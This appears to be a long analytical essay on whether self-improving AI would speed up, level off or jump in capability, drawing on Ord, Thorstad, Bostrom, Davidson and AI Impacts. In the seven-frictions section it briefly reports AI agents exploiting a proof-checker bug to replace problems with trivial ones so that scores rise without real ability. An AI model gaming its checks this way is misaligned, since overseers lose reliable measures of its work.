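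If a laboratory starts a three-month training run every month, it also finishes a new model every month. But a model that finishes in March can only help with runs that start in March or later, and the first of those ends in June, so the laboratory produces twelve new models a year but only four generations. The asymptote depends on how long an improvement takes to contribute to a further improvement, and overlapping the runs does not shorten that time.

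Ord also has a continuous version, in which the rate of improvement depends on A's level some time earlier. Progress never pauses in this model, but if the delay is fixed, there is still no asymptote. With a three-month delay, the rate of improvement during any three months depends only on A's levels during the previous three. Those levels are finite, so A is still finite at the end, and the same argument applies to the next three months.

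In the example that began this section, where dA/dt = A² and A starts at 1, A becomes infinite at the end of the first year. With a three-month delay, and A constant at 1 until the start, A is just under 3 at that point. It reaches about 47 by the end of the second year and more than 4,000 six months later. So Ord's result still holds when rounds overlap, and growth can still be extremely fast.

A combination of fast and slow loops is harder to dismiss. If a fast loop could keep improving AI without limit, and its rounds got shorter quickly enough, there would be an asymptote however long pretraining took. Davidson suggests that more efficient running of models and other improvements made after training could allow a very fast takeoff without retraining from scratch. Ord would reply that such loops, on their own, soon stop producing improvements. That is plausible for scaffolds but less clear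 for further training of an existing model, which changes the model itself, and Ord offers no measurements of how far such training could go. Even so, an asymptote would require the length of these rounds to shrink towards zero, and nobody has proposed a way to do that.

### From human speed to machine speed

Ord finds it plausible that growth will start as an exponential at human speed, accelerate, become an exponential at machine speed, and then plateau. A lower limit on the generation time accounts for this history. Ord assumes here that each round multiplies capability by a constant factor, so growth accelerates only while AI is making the rounds shorter.

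For example, suppose every round doubles capability, the first takes a year, and each later round is 10% shorter than the one before. If rounds can keep getting shorter indefinitely, capability grows without limit as the ten-year mark approaches. If no round can take less than a month, growth follows the same curve for about nine years, and capability doubles 24 times. After that, it doubles every month, or about 4,000-fold a year. If capability had a ceiling another 24 doublings higher, this machine-speed phase would last only about two years.

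For those nine years, a model with an asymptote would fit the data perfectly, so the curve could not show whether there was a floor. Measuring the rounds directly might give some warning, for example if training runs had stopped getting shorter while everything else sped up. Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

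He does not think self-improving AI is safe just because an asymptote is hard to reach. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring as much progress as a decade of human research did before. Companies and governments would have a tenth of the time to respond to each new system.

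## Ceilings on capability and growth that levels off

The simplest equation for growth that levels off adds one term to the exponential:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

The percentage growth rate is k(1 − A/K), where K is the ceiling. It is close to k when A is far below K and falls to zero as A approaches K. The result is an S-shaped curve called a logistic curve.

A ceiling is very hard to see in early data. When A is at 1% of K, its growth rate is only 1% below the exponential rate. Suppose A doubles once a year when it is far below K. Going from 1% to 2% of K takes a year and five days, and going from 5% to 10% takes 13 months. The next three doublings take 14, 17 and 31 months and bring A to 80% of K, which is too close to the ceiling for another doubling. By the time the slowdown is large enough to stand out from noise, only two or three doublings are left.

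Early data also reveal little about how high the ceiling is. A ceiling 100 times the present level allows between six and seven more doublings, and one 10,000 times the present level allows thirteen, yet the growth rates the two imply today differ by less than 1%.

Faster growth can level off too. Ord subtracts a damping term that starts small and eventually cancels the growth. In the earlier example, where dA/dt = A² and A starts at 1, A would become infinite after exactly one year without damping. With a damping term that puts the ceiling at 1,000, A is only 10 after almost eleven months, but it passes 500 about thirteen hours before the year is up and 990 about fourteen hours after. A curve can therefore approach its ceiling very quickly, though a minimum time per round of improvement would slow this down.

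Damping could come from a system nearing an optimum and running out of room to improve. It could also come from strain as the system gets larger and more complex, in which case progress might stop well short of any optimum. Ideas getting harder to find is a different effect, because it can slow growth without ever stopping it, as in the power-law equation with p below 1.

### How high the plateau might be

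Ord lists six kinds of ceiling, which have different implications for how far above human level a plateau would be.

One possible ceiling is a limit on intelligence itself. Even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game that started from a bad enough position, and could not predict some chaotic systems. If progress leveled off at this limit, AI would still be far better than people at most intellectual work, though perhaps not at long-range weather forecasting.

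Energy and matter might run out first. The solar system has one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and expansion beyond it would be slow. Capability would probably still rise far above human level, then keep growing very gradually.

The type of hardware or algorithm could impose a lower ceiling. The best possible silicon chip may perform far below what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may make poor use of the computing power it runs on. Genewein and colleagues explain that designers of algorithms build in assumptions that narrow the search for solutions. This makes learning much faster but can also exclude the best solutions, however much computing power is available. So the same assumptions can cause both rapid early progress and a low ceiling. It is hard to say where such a ceiling would be relative to human level, and it would last only until somebody found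 a different approach.

*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay from the early period of ChatGPT, predicted that generative AI would level off well short of superhuman general ability, and that rapid progress would resume only once developers added capabilities such as memory and iterative exploration. Developers have since added long chains of reasoning, retrieval and tool use. Genewein and colleagues cite a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that an AI system produced in 2026, many with proofs that a computer can check. This progress suggests that a ceiling on one version of a technique may not hold for long, though it does not refute the essay, which allowed for a series of S-curves.

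Limits in training data would probably make capability level off at different points in different fields. People leave much of what they know unwritten, especially about physical skills and local circumstances, so a system might far exceed them at mathematics but remain mediocre at work that depends on this unwritten knowledge.

Finally, growth in capability could stall early because of some weakness in the AI system that started it. This could happen just above human level or at almost any other level, so two intelligence explosions could end at different levels.

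Training data and an early stall give the most reason to expect a plateau near human level. Genewein and colleagues think such a plateau is unlikely, at least for groups of AI systems. Even if no single system ever surpassed a person, growth in computing power could make it possible to run millions of systems and organize them into something far more capable than any human institution. Genewein and colleagues don't know how wide a range of problems such groups could handle.

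### A theoretical endpoint

The top of the scale has a mathematical definition. Genewein and colleagues use the Legg–Hutter score, which two of them, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, devised. It averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks, giving more weight to simpler ones. AIXI, also called Universal AI, has the highest possible score, though other agents can beat it at particular tasks. It considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, starts by giving simpler hypotheses exponentially more weight, and adjusts the weights as evidence comes in, choosing the actions with the highest expected total reward.

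No computer can run AIXI. Programs can approximate it and improve with more computing power, but brute-force versions improve steadily only if their computing power grows very rapidly.

This theory establishes that the scale has an upper end, but not how close a machine with a given supply of energy could get to it. In chess, for example, provably perfect play would require an impossibly large search, so even a superintelligence would not achieve it, but programs play superb chess on modest hardware with good approximations. Genewein and colleagues point out that for many problems the only way to learn how good an approximation can be is to find it and run it. They also list limits from physics, logic and the time that real experiments take, but concede that these do not settle whether a superintelligence could, for example, "cure" ageing.

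### Seven frictions

Genewein and colleagues also list seven things that could slow or stop progress between AGI and superintelligence, each with possible remedies:

| Friction | How it could slow progress | What could offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers run out of good new training data | Simulations and data that AI systems generate |
| Resources | Money, chips and energy cannot grow fast enough | Income from AI, more efficient systems |
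| Neural networks | The present approach proves insufficient | Extensions of it, or a new approach |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort | AI systems that do research more efficiently |
| New concepts | Systems trained on human ideas cannot form new ones | Learning by interaction, large groups of systems |
| Evaluation | Developers cannot grade superhuman work | AI assistance with grading |
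| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public opposition lead to restrictions | Economic and military competition |

Genewein and colleagues regard the size of each effect as an open question. Most of these frictions would delay progress without limiting how far it can go, but the ones involving evaluation and new concepts could act more like a ceiling.

A self-improving system needs some way to tell whether a change is an improvement. In one case study, a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Others copied the trick, though some objected, tried to alert the organizers and staged a boycott. If such errors go unnoticed, scores keep rising while ability does not. People could correct the grading of work they understand, but they may not understand superhuman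 work, so self-improvement could stall at the point where grading stops being reliable.

The worry about concepts comes from Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the report and suspects that systems trained on human ideas can recombine them but cannot discover fundamentally new ones. The report describes a thought experiment in which a modern model is trained on the usual quantity of text, all of it limited to the science of the time before Newton. The model seems very unlikely to work out general relativity. But people at that time could not have done so either, and their successors needed more than two centuries of observation and experiment. The thought experiment is therefore better evidence that new science requires observation and experiment than that AI systems could never produce it. If that requirement is the constraint, progress could go no faster than experiments allow, but it would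 not have to stop.

### The complexity brake

Similar arguments predate modern AI systems. In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves challenged Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity by 2045. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their idea of a "complexity brake", in which the brain becomes harder to understand as researchers learn more about it, because closer study keeps revealing more variation.

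The brake mattered because of how Allen thought human-level AI would have to be developed. According to AI Impacts' summary of his argument, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, he thought the software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a method of duplicating brains, or the creation of something equivalent from scratch. He argued that understanding the brain well enough by 2045 would require a massive acceleration in science.

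In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had cited only a 2001 essay and had not addressed the arguments in *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil argued from accelerating returns, in which better technology speeds up the next advance. That effect and the complexity brake can both be real, and their relative strength determines whether progress speeds up or slows down.

AI developers have since made most of their progress by the from-scratch route, training large neural networks without first having a detailed theory of the brain. The brake could therefore be real in neuroscience and still have little effect on AI. A more general version, in which every field gets harder as it advances, is not as easy to avoid.

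### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

The philosopher David Thorstad builds on that general version. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he rejects the strong hypothesis that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence and gives four further reasons for doubting it, though he does not claim that such growth is impossible.

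**Good ideas get harder to find.** American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Keeping up the regular doubling of transistors on a chip took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad argues that the growing difficulty comes from the problems, not the researchers, so replacing people with AI systems would not avoid it.

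The chip figures show that research effort was not constant, which seriously weakens an argument by another philosopher, Nick Bostrom. He had supposed that computing systems doubled in capability every eighteen months under roughly constant effort. If so, adding the systems' own growing effort would produce a vertical asymptote.

Genewein and colleagues reply that an eighteen-fold increase is small for artificial researchers. They estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year, which would let a laboratory run eighteen times as many copies after about fifteen months. However, much of that growth comes from better chips and algorithms, so it depends on the research that is getting harder. Growth in spending alone, which they put at 2.5-fold a year, would take a little over three years to produce the same increase. This is still much faster than the four decades over which chip research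 became eighteen times harder, but the artificial researchers would also need computing power for their experiments.

**Bottlenecks.** If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit and the rest cannot be sped up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Thorstad thinks some step, such as mining materials or building factories, will probably resist acceleration. This is a good argument against unlimited acceleration, but a bottleneck limits the speed of progress, not the level it eventually reaches. That limit would rise if somebody found a way to speed up the slow part.

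**Physical limits.** The best transistors are only about ten atoms across, chips overheat if too much energy passes through them, and new factories cost billions of dollars. Thorstad expects any route to better AI to run into limits like these eventually, and few people would disagree. But this evidence is about silicon chips, which in Ord's terms makes it evidence of a ceiling on one type of hardware. It doesn't show how much better software could become on existing chips, or how far silicon is from the limits of physics.

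**More computing power brings modest gains.** Thorstad cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but it would be odd to say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If intelligence grows this slowly with computing power, even exponential growth in intelligence would need super-exponential growth in computing power.

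Part of the answer is that the standard rating in chess and Go is logarithmic, so exponential gains in playing strength appear linear. Another part is that modest gains can have large consequences. *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues this in reply to the writer Ramez Naam, who suggested that the difficulty of designing a mind might rise with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as its makers could then design a successor only about 70% as intelligent as itself, because the square root of 2 is about 70% of 2. But by the same arithmetic, the makers could not have built anything more intelligent than themselves. They must have used more time or computing power, and the AI could do that too. The essay objects that Naam holds resources fixed, and that two agents facing the same mathematical limits can still differ enormously in speed.

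These replies weaken Thorstad's last argument without refuting it. Genewein and colleagues accept that progress would be slow if steady gains in capability required exponential growth in effective compute, and they do not claim to know whether this is the case.

Like Ord, Thorstad warns against extrapolating from a limited range of observations across many orders of magnitude. He is criticizing the philosopher David Chalmers, who supported a general claim about intelligence and design ability by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. The warning applies equally to Thorstad's own evidence of diminishing returns, though he can fairly reply that the burden of proof is on the other side. That is a good reason to doubt growth through many orders of magnitude, but a weaker reason to doubt a few years of unusually fast progress.

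### The last step before a ceiling

A ceiling does make the last step before it the hardest. On the logistic curve that starts by doubling once a year, going from 49% to 50% of the ceiling takes three weeks, while going from 98% to 99% takes just over a year. (Counted in halvings of the remaining gap, though, progress near the ceiling is steady.)

The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is a practical example. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the optimum, according to *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Removing the last fraction of a percentage point in such problems can take enormous amounts of computation and may well be the hardest part, but a delivery company would gain almost nothing from it.

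A ceiling makes the step to human level hard only if it is close to human level. If the ceiling were 1,000 times human level on the scale that A measures, growth at human level would be only 0.1% below the exponential rate. If the ceiling were 10% above human level, growth at human level would be about 91% below the exponential rate.

There is no general reason to expect capability to level off near human level. Game-playing systems have already gone far beyond people, and some of them learned by playing against themselves rather than depending on human examples. This method is harder to use for work that has no reliable score, so a ceiling near human level remains more plausible there.

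Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assume that software will still be far from its ceiling when AI systems can first fully automate AI research. They suppose that software efficiency could then improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, which is 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent tenfold growth in effective compute a year. They run their model many times, each time drawing the distance at random from that range, along with values for the other main parameters.

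They estimate about a 60% chance of at least three years of progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten. The assumed ceiling is always at least six years of progress away, so it cannot rule out three. But if the draws are log-uniform over the range, as the paper describes, the ceiling is less than ten years of progress away in slightly over half of the runs, and those runs cannot produce ten.

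Davidson and Houlden illustrate such numbers with an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Six years of progress, a millionfold increase in effective compute, might turn 30,000 automated researchers that match top human experts and think at 30 times human speed into 30 million much more capable ones that think at 120 times human speed.

Davidson and Houlden admit that the distance to the ceiling is largely guesswork, and they put little faith in the model's specific numbers. A limit on software would also apply only to a given stock of computers. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops, of which software is only one, so better chips or more of them could allow further growth after software had stopped improving.

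## The point at which self-improvement sustains itself

A ceiling limits how far self-improvement can go, while the feedback threshold determines whether progress speeds up or slows down on the way. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which can die out or grow.

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. The multiplication factor of a pile of uranium is the average number of further splits that each split causes. If the factor is 0.99, one split leads to about 100 splits in total and the reaction dies out. If it is 1.01, the reaction is about 21,000 times larger after a thousand generations.

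A pile just below the threshold, with a factor of 0.99, can still multiply the effect of neutrons from an outside source a hundredfold, but the reaction dies away without that source. AI that made human researchers much more productive could similarly speed up progress a great deal while still depending on people.

The comparison is not exact, because a chain reaction grows exponentially above its threshold and shrinks below it. Self-improving AI would grow faster than exponentially above the feedback threshold, and below it would still improve, but ever more slowly.

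### Effort, resistance and the crossover

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes the speed of self-improvement with a simple equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If both double, the system improves at the same speed as before. *Superintelligence 6*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, describes what he calls the crossover, the point after which most of the effort comes from the system itself. Further progress then increases the effort, so intelligence could rise very quickly unless recalcitrance rises too. Bostrom distinguishes slow takeoffs lasting decades or centuries, moderate ones lasting months or years, and fast ones lasting minutes to days.

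The equation can describe any of these, because Bostrom gives no units for intelligence and no formula for how resistance changes. *Superintelligence 6* objects that all sorts of projects receive more and more effort without taking over the world. To show that AI is different, Bostrom would have needed to say roughly how much the effort would grow and where the crossover lies.

### Deriving the condition

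Eth and Davidson use a toy model in which research papers are the unit of progress. One AI system writes one paper a month, and two papers double the system's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two systems. Suppose each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the one before. The second doubling then takes six papers, which two systems write in three months, and the third takes 18 papers, which four systems write in four and a half months. Progress slows even though the number of systems keeps doubling.

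If each doubling instead takes only 50% more papers than the last, the second takes one and a half months and the third just over one month. All the doublings together would take eight months. The border between the two cases is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

The standard economic model of research expresses the same contest with two exponents. Ord writes it as

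dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for their productivity. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 52% faster. The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β = 0.5, each doubling of A reduces the percentage growth rate by about 29% for the same number of researchers.

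Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δL^λ/A^β, which is effort divided by resistance, as in Bostrom's equation. If the number of human researchers, L, is fixed, the growth rate falls as A rises, so steady exponential growth requires a growing workforce.

AI can supply that workforce. Let A now be the efficiency of AI software, measured as the amount of research labour that AI systems can do with a given amount of computing power. If AI does all the research with total computing power C, then L = CA. Substituting this into the equation gives

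dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, this is the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if p is above 1, which means that λ is larger than β, or that

r = λ/β

is above 1.

This ratio is also the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If the number of researchers keeps growing by 10% a year, cumulative effort eventually grows by 10% a year too. A steady growth rate requires L^λ and A^β to grow at the same pace, so efficiency grows by about 10% × λ/β a year. We can therefore estimate r while people are still doing the research, by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of the number of researchers.

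Ord notes that this is a model of a labour explosion, because software improvements in the model only increase how much work human-level systems can do. The systems could also make themselves more intelligent, and presumably would when that sped up progress, so the model is something of a lower bound.

### Either side of the threshold

Suppose β is 0.5 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes one month. If λ is 0.6, then r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. If λ is 0.4, then r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 7% more time.

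| Gain in efficiency | Time if r = 1.2 | Time if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-fold | 2.8 months | 3.2 months |
| About a thousandfold | 7.5 months | 14 months |
| About a millionfold | 11 months | 3.5 years |
| About a billionfold | 13 months | 8 years |
| Infinite | 15 months | never |

The two paths reach an eightfold gain less than two weeks apart, but only one grows to infinity in a finite time. Crossing the threshold therefore changes the long-run outcome without causing a jump at the moment of crossing.

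Progress below the threshold can also be fast. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which the first doubling after full automation takes a month and r is 0.7. They leave out duplicated work, so each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. Software still becomes about 30 times better within a year. They think this might roughly match the current pace of AI progress from better software, better chips and more spending combined. People who had planned for a slowdown could find that year hard to handle, since the AI would already be able to do all AI research.

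The value of r also does not determine how quickly progress accelerates. If λ were 0.06 and β were 0.05, r would still be 1.2, but each doubling would take only 0.7% less time than the one before.

### Why the crossover is not the threshold

Bostrom's crossover comes when AI does more than half of the work, but that may not be enough to make the feedback sustain itself. Suppose AI does half of the research, measured by how much it contributes, and the number of human researchers stays the same. If software becomes 1% more efficient, AI labour rises by 1% but total research effort rises by only 0.5%, so the feedback is half as strong as it would be under full automation.

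More generally, self-improvement sustains itself when AI's share of the work multiplied by r exceeds 1. If r is 2, this threshold coincides with the crossover. If r is 1.2, AI has to do about 83% of the work before that happens. If r is below 1, even full automation isn't enough, and the system can pass the crossover while its progress keeps slowing down.

The feedback strengthens gradually as AI's share of the work rises. If r = 1.2, the threshold is 83%, but researchers would have little reason to notice when the share crossed it on the way from 80% to 86%.

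### Estimating r

Eth and Davidson rely mainly on work by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Epoch compared improvements in image recognition software with growth in the number of researchers in the field. Its central estimate of r was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing systems learn from data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

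Most of these figures are above 1, but they cover narrow kinds of software and only some kinds of improvement. Eth and Davidson raise them to between 1 and 4 to allow for new capabilities and for improvements made after a model's initial training. Past software research benefited from growing computing power, which their scenario holds fixed, so they then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, with the threshold of 1 well inside it.

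Davidson and Houlden go through similar adjustments one at a time:

| Step | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition, from Epoch | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after pretraining | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger computers to design for | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before AI can do all the research | 1.2 |

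The last step assumes that full automation arrives around 2030. The final estimate is only 20% above the threshold, while single steps change the estimate by as much as a factor of two. In particular, the second step doubles r on the basis of small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest about 2.5. Without that step, the same calculation would end at about 0.6. (Davidson and Houlden also estimate r from the efficiency of running AI alone and get 1 to 2, but they do not apply the last three deductions to that figure.)

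They allow for this uncertainty by letting r vary from 0.4 to 3.6, and in nearly 60% of their model's runs it is above 1. They separately estimate a 60% chance that AI makes at least three years of progress within one year. That estimate depends heavily on how much faster software research becomes when AI first takes it over.

To estimate that initial speed-up, Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. In a simple model, this 900-fold increase in labour makes progress only about 15 times as fast, because some work is duplicated and the supply of computing power is fixed. Surveys of AI researchers imply gains between 10-fold and 28-fold. Davidson and Houlden choose a more cautious range of 2-fold to 32-fold, with a median of 8-fold.

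They also assume that software has recently produced half of all AI progress, so getting three years of overall progress from software alone requires six years of software progress. An initial speed-up of more than sixfold would achieve this if it lasted for a year, without accelerating further. About 60% of their sampled values for the initial speed-up are above six. A person could therefore accept their forecast of three years of progress in one while doubting that r is above 1. Their forecast of ten years in one depends much more on acceleration.

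In their model, r can also fall back below the threshold of 1. They assume that r falls steadily towards zero as software approaches its ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance to the ceiling, measured in doublings. Progress slows from then on, even though most of the possible improvements are still to come. If r starts at 2.4, progress accelerates for more than half the distance.

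*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that these estimates rest on weak data and badly specified models. It finds suggestive but very uncertain evidence that r is above 1, and recommends targeted experiments. A reader's comment on the paper proposes that researchers instead study what prevents AI from doing the necessary work, such as its need for large amounts of data or its inability to keep learning on the job. Such studies would help predict when AI could take over the research, but someone would still have to measure how fast the research was getting harder.

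### Adding chips to the loop

Software is only part of what determines how much research AI can do. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) also considers AI that designs better chips, and AI and robots that build more of them. It gives rough probabilities that each feedback loop would be strong enough to sustain acceleration, assuming that people do nothing to slow it down:

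| Feedback loop | Alone | With the loops above it |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 50% | – |
| Chip technology | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | 80% | 90% |

For chip technology, Forethought starts from a historical r of about 5, counting both equipment and people as research effort. Human thinking accounts for perhaps 60% of that effort, which lowers r to 3. Better chips also allow more capable AI to be trained, which might double r to 6. Forethought then lowers r to about 4 because easy improvements run out, and lowers it further because many experts think current chip designs are nearing physical limits. It still expects r to be comfortably above 1.

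In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and chip factories, so r is about 1 before the technology improves. Any improvement in the robots would push r above 1. Scarce raw materials could lower it, though in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity.

The values of r for different loops add together. Suppose doubling research effort doubles software efficiency 0.7 times and chip performance 0.6 times. Neither loop could sustain acceleration alone, but the amount of work AI can do depends on the product of the two, so it doubles 1.3 times and the combined loop is above the threshold.

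Forethought's probabilities rise less than this rule might suggest because the same mistake could affect several loops. For example, if extra intelligence does little to speed up research, all three loops are weaker. The probabilities are also judgements from a rough research note. They are not independent of the estimates above, because they use much of the same data from Epoch and the figure for chips comes from Davidson's earlier work.

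The chip loops take far longer to complete a cycle than the software loop, so they could pass the threshold and still take years to produce obvious acceleration.

### The condition for a whole economy

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the condition to an economy with many linked sectors. Progress in one sector can help research in another, as better chips help software research. Higher output also pays for more research and more chips. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

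In the model in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, three factors determine whether growth becomes explosive: the share of income that goes to workers, how quickly research returns diminish in each technology sector, and the share of tasks that AI performs in each sector. If AI takes over the same share of tasks in every sector, a share of only 13% is enough for explosive growth.

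A stripped-down calculation helps to explain why such a small share could be enough. Suppose AI does 14% of the work in every sector, the human workforce stays the same size, and r is 1.2 for software and 5 for chip technology. A 1% increase in AI labour then has these effects:

- Research effort rises by 0.14%, which improves software by about 0.17% and chips by 0.7%.
- Output also rises by 0.14%, once firms have added machines in proportion, and the extra income buys 0.14% more chips.

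Together these changes increase AI labour by another 1.01%, slightly more than the original 1%, so the loop sustains itself. About 70% of this increase comes through chip technology. This fits the economists' finding that automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods.

The effects become much larger near the threshold. At 8% automation, each 1% of extra AI labour in the stripped-down version leads to another 0.58%, then 0.33% and so on, for a total of about 2.4%. In their full model, Davidson and colleagues find that 8% automation is enough to double the economy's long-run growth rate. At that point the economy is like a pile of uranium that multiplies neutrons from an outside source but can't sustain a reaction of its own.

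The paper's best-known result comes from a simulation in which AI takes over all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and the model then reaches a mathematical singularity within six years. In the simplified version, the 5% adds about 0.3 to the combined r, so the whole system would still be above the threshold if software research had an r as low as 0.7. In the software-only models, an r of 0.7 leads to a slowdown.

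The simulation behind the six-year figure assumes that the output of human and AI tasks is fairly easy to substitute, so slow human tasks never hold the rest back severely. The economists think such bottlenecks matter, but find that automating new tasks fast enough can overcome them. The simulation also assumes that returns to research stay close to their historical values. For chips, which provide much of the feedback, that requires a trend to continue that physical limits may soon end.

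The date of the singularity is also sensitive to the strength of the feedback. Davidson and colleagues point out that growth only slightly above the threshold might take many decades to reach infinity. If each round of improvement has a minimum length, as Ord argues, output would never become infinite. The simulation is best read as an estimate of when growth could become extremely fast under favourable conditions. Passing 13%, or any other threshold, would not mean that a singularity was six years away.

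### How partial automation makes the approach gradual

Eth and Davidson expect AI to take over most research tasks before it can do all of them. People would then spend more of their time on the remaining tasks, so research would speed up well before AI could do it without human help. A model that begins with full automation omits this period, so it can make the change in AI research seem sudden.

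Davidson and Houlden include this period in a variant of their model. AI first makes software progress 10% faster, and its contribution then grows linearly for five years. If the final speed-up is eightfold, then halfway through the five years software is improving more than four times as fast as it did before. By the time AI can do all the research, it has used up some of the easiest improvements.

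Progress can be fast even after a gradual approach. In this variant, the chance of at least three years of progress within one year is still about 60%, and the chance of at least ten years of progress rises from under 20% to about 30%. The increase is probably due to different inputs. Davidson and Houlden give this variant a higher median r (1.7) and a more distant ceiling because it starts earlier, when software is less advanced. The increase therefore isn't evidence that a slower start makes an explosion more likely.

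Partial automation also makes the threshold harder to detect. While AI is taking over more of the work, progress can accelerate even if r is below 1, because total research effort is rising quickly. That acceleration ends once AI does all of the work.

Suppose software first doubles every three months, and automation gradually shortens this to eleven days. If λ and β have the values in the earlier table, ten further doublings would shorten the doubling time to less than six days with r = 1.2, or lengthen it to about 23 days with r = 0.8. Those ten doublings would take roughly three months with r = 1.2 and five months with r = 0.8. An observer could watch progress accelerate for years and still need several weeks or months after full automation to learn which side of the threshold AI was on.

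## Whether capability jumps when machines reach human level

AI can cross the feedback threshold without a jump in capability, but many people who expect a sudden singularity imagine a jump from a system well below human level at most work to a successor far above it. How likely this is depends on how often technologies improve in jumps and on whether intelligence differs from other technologies.

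### Measuring a jump in years

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, defines a discontinuity as a jump above the past trend and measures it by how many years early the progress came. Suppose a metric stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If a new development takes it to 800 today, it has gained 200 units, which would have taken 100 years at the old rate. The gain took only five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

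AI Impacts calls jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and longer ones large. It calls a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point falls outside any plausible continuation of it. Deciding whether a jump is robust takes judgement, as does deciding whether the earlier trend was linear or exponential.

The method does not work for measures that start at zero. The first scooter of a new brand counts as infinitely many years of progress in the number of such scooters, but it is not a technological revolution. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) treats such cases separately.

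### What happened with earlier technologies

AI Impacts looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, partly by asking the public for suggestions, and then for historical data on them. This produced 38 trends in about 21 areas. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and twelve had one that was both large and robust. Ten events caused all of these large, robust jumps, including the following:

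| Event | Measure | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 years |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 years |
| The Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object | 227 years |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 years |
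| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 years |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 years |

Some famous inventions caused no such jump. Penicillin did not cause a sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend, though that trend covers a very short period.

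*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that a trend had about a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump in any given year, yet such jumps accounted for about 14% of all the progress in an average trend. The lower figure is roughly the right starting point for estimating whether AI will jump next year. The higher figure is more relevant to whether AI will pass human level in a jump, because that question is about a particular stretch of progress, whenever it occurs.

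Even so, 14% is probably too high for an ordinary technology, since AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to jump. *A prior for technological discontinuities* describes a separate count in which 12 of 50 technologies had big jumps. If closer study confirmed a third of those, 4 in 50 technologies would have a large, robust jump, and the essay suggests that even this may be an overestimate.

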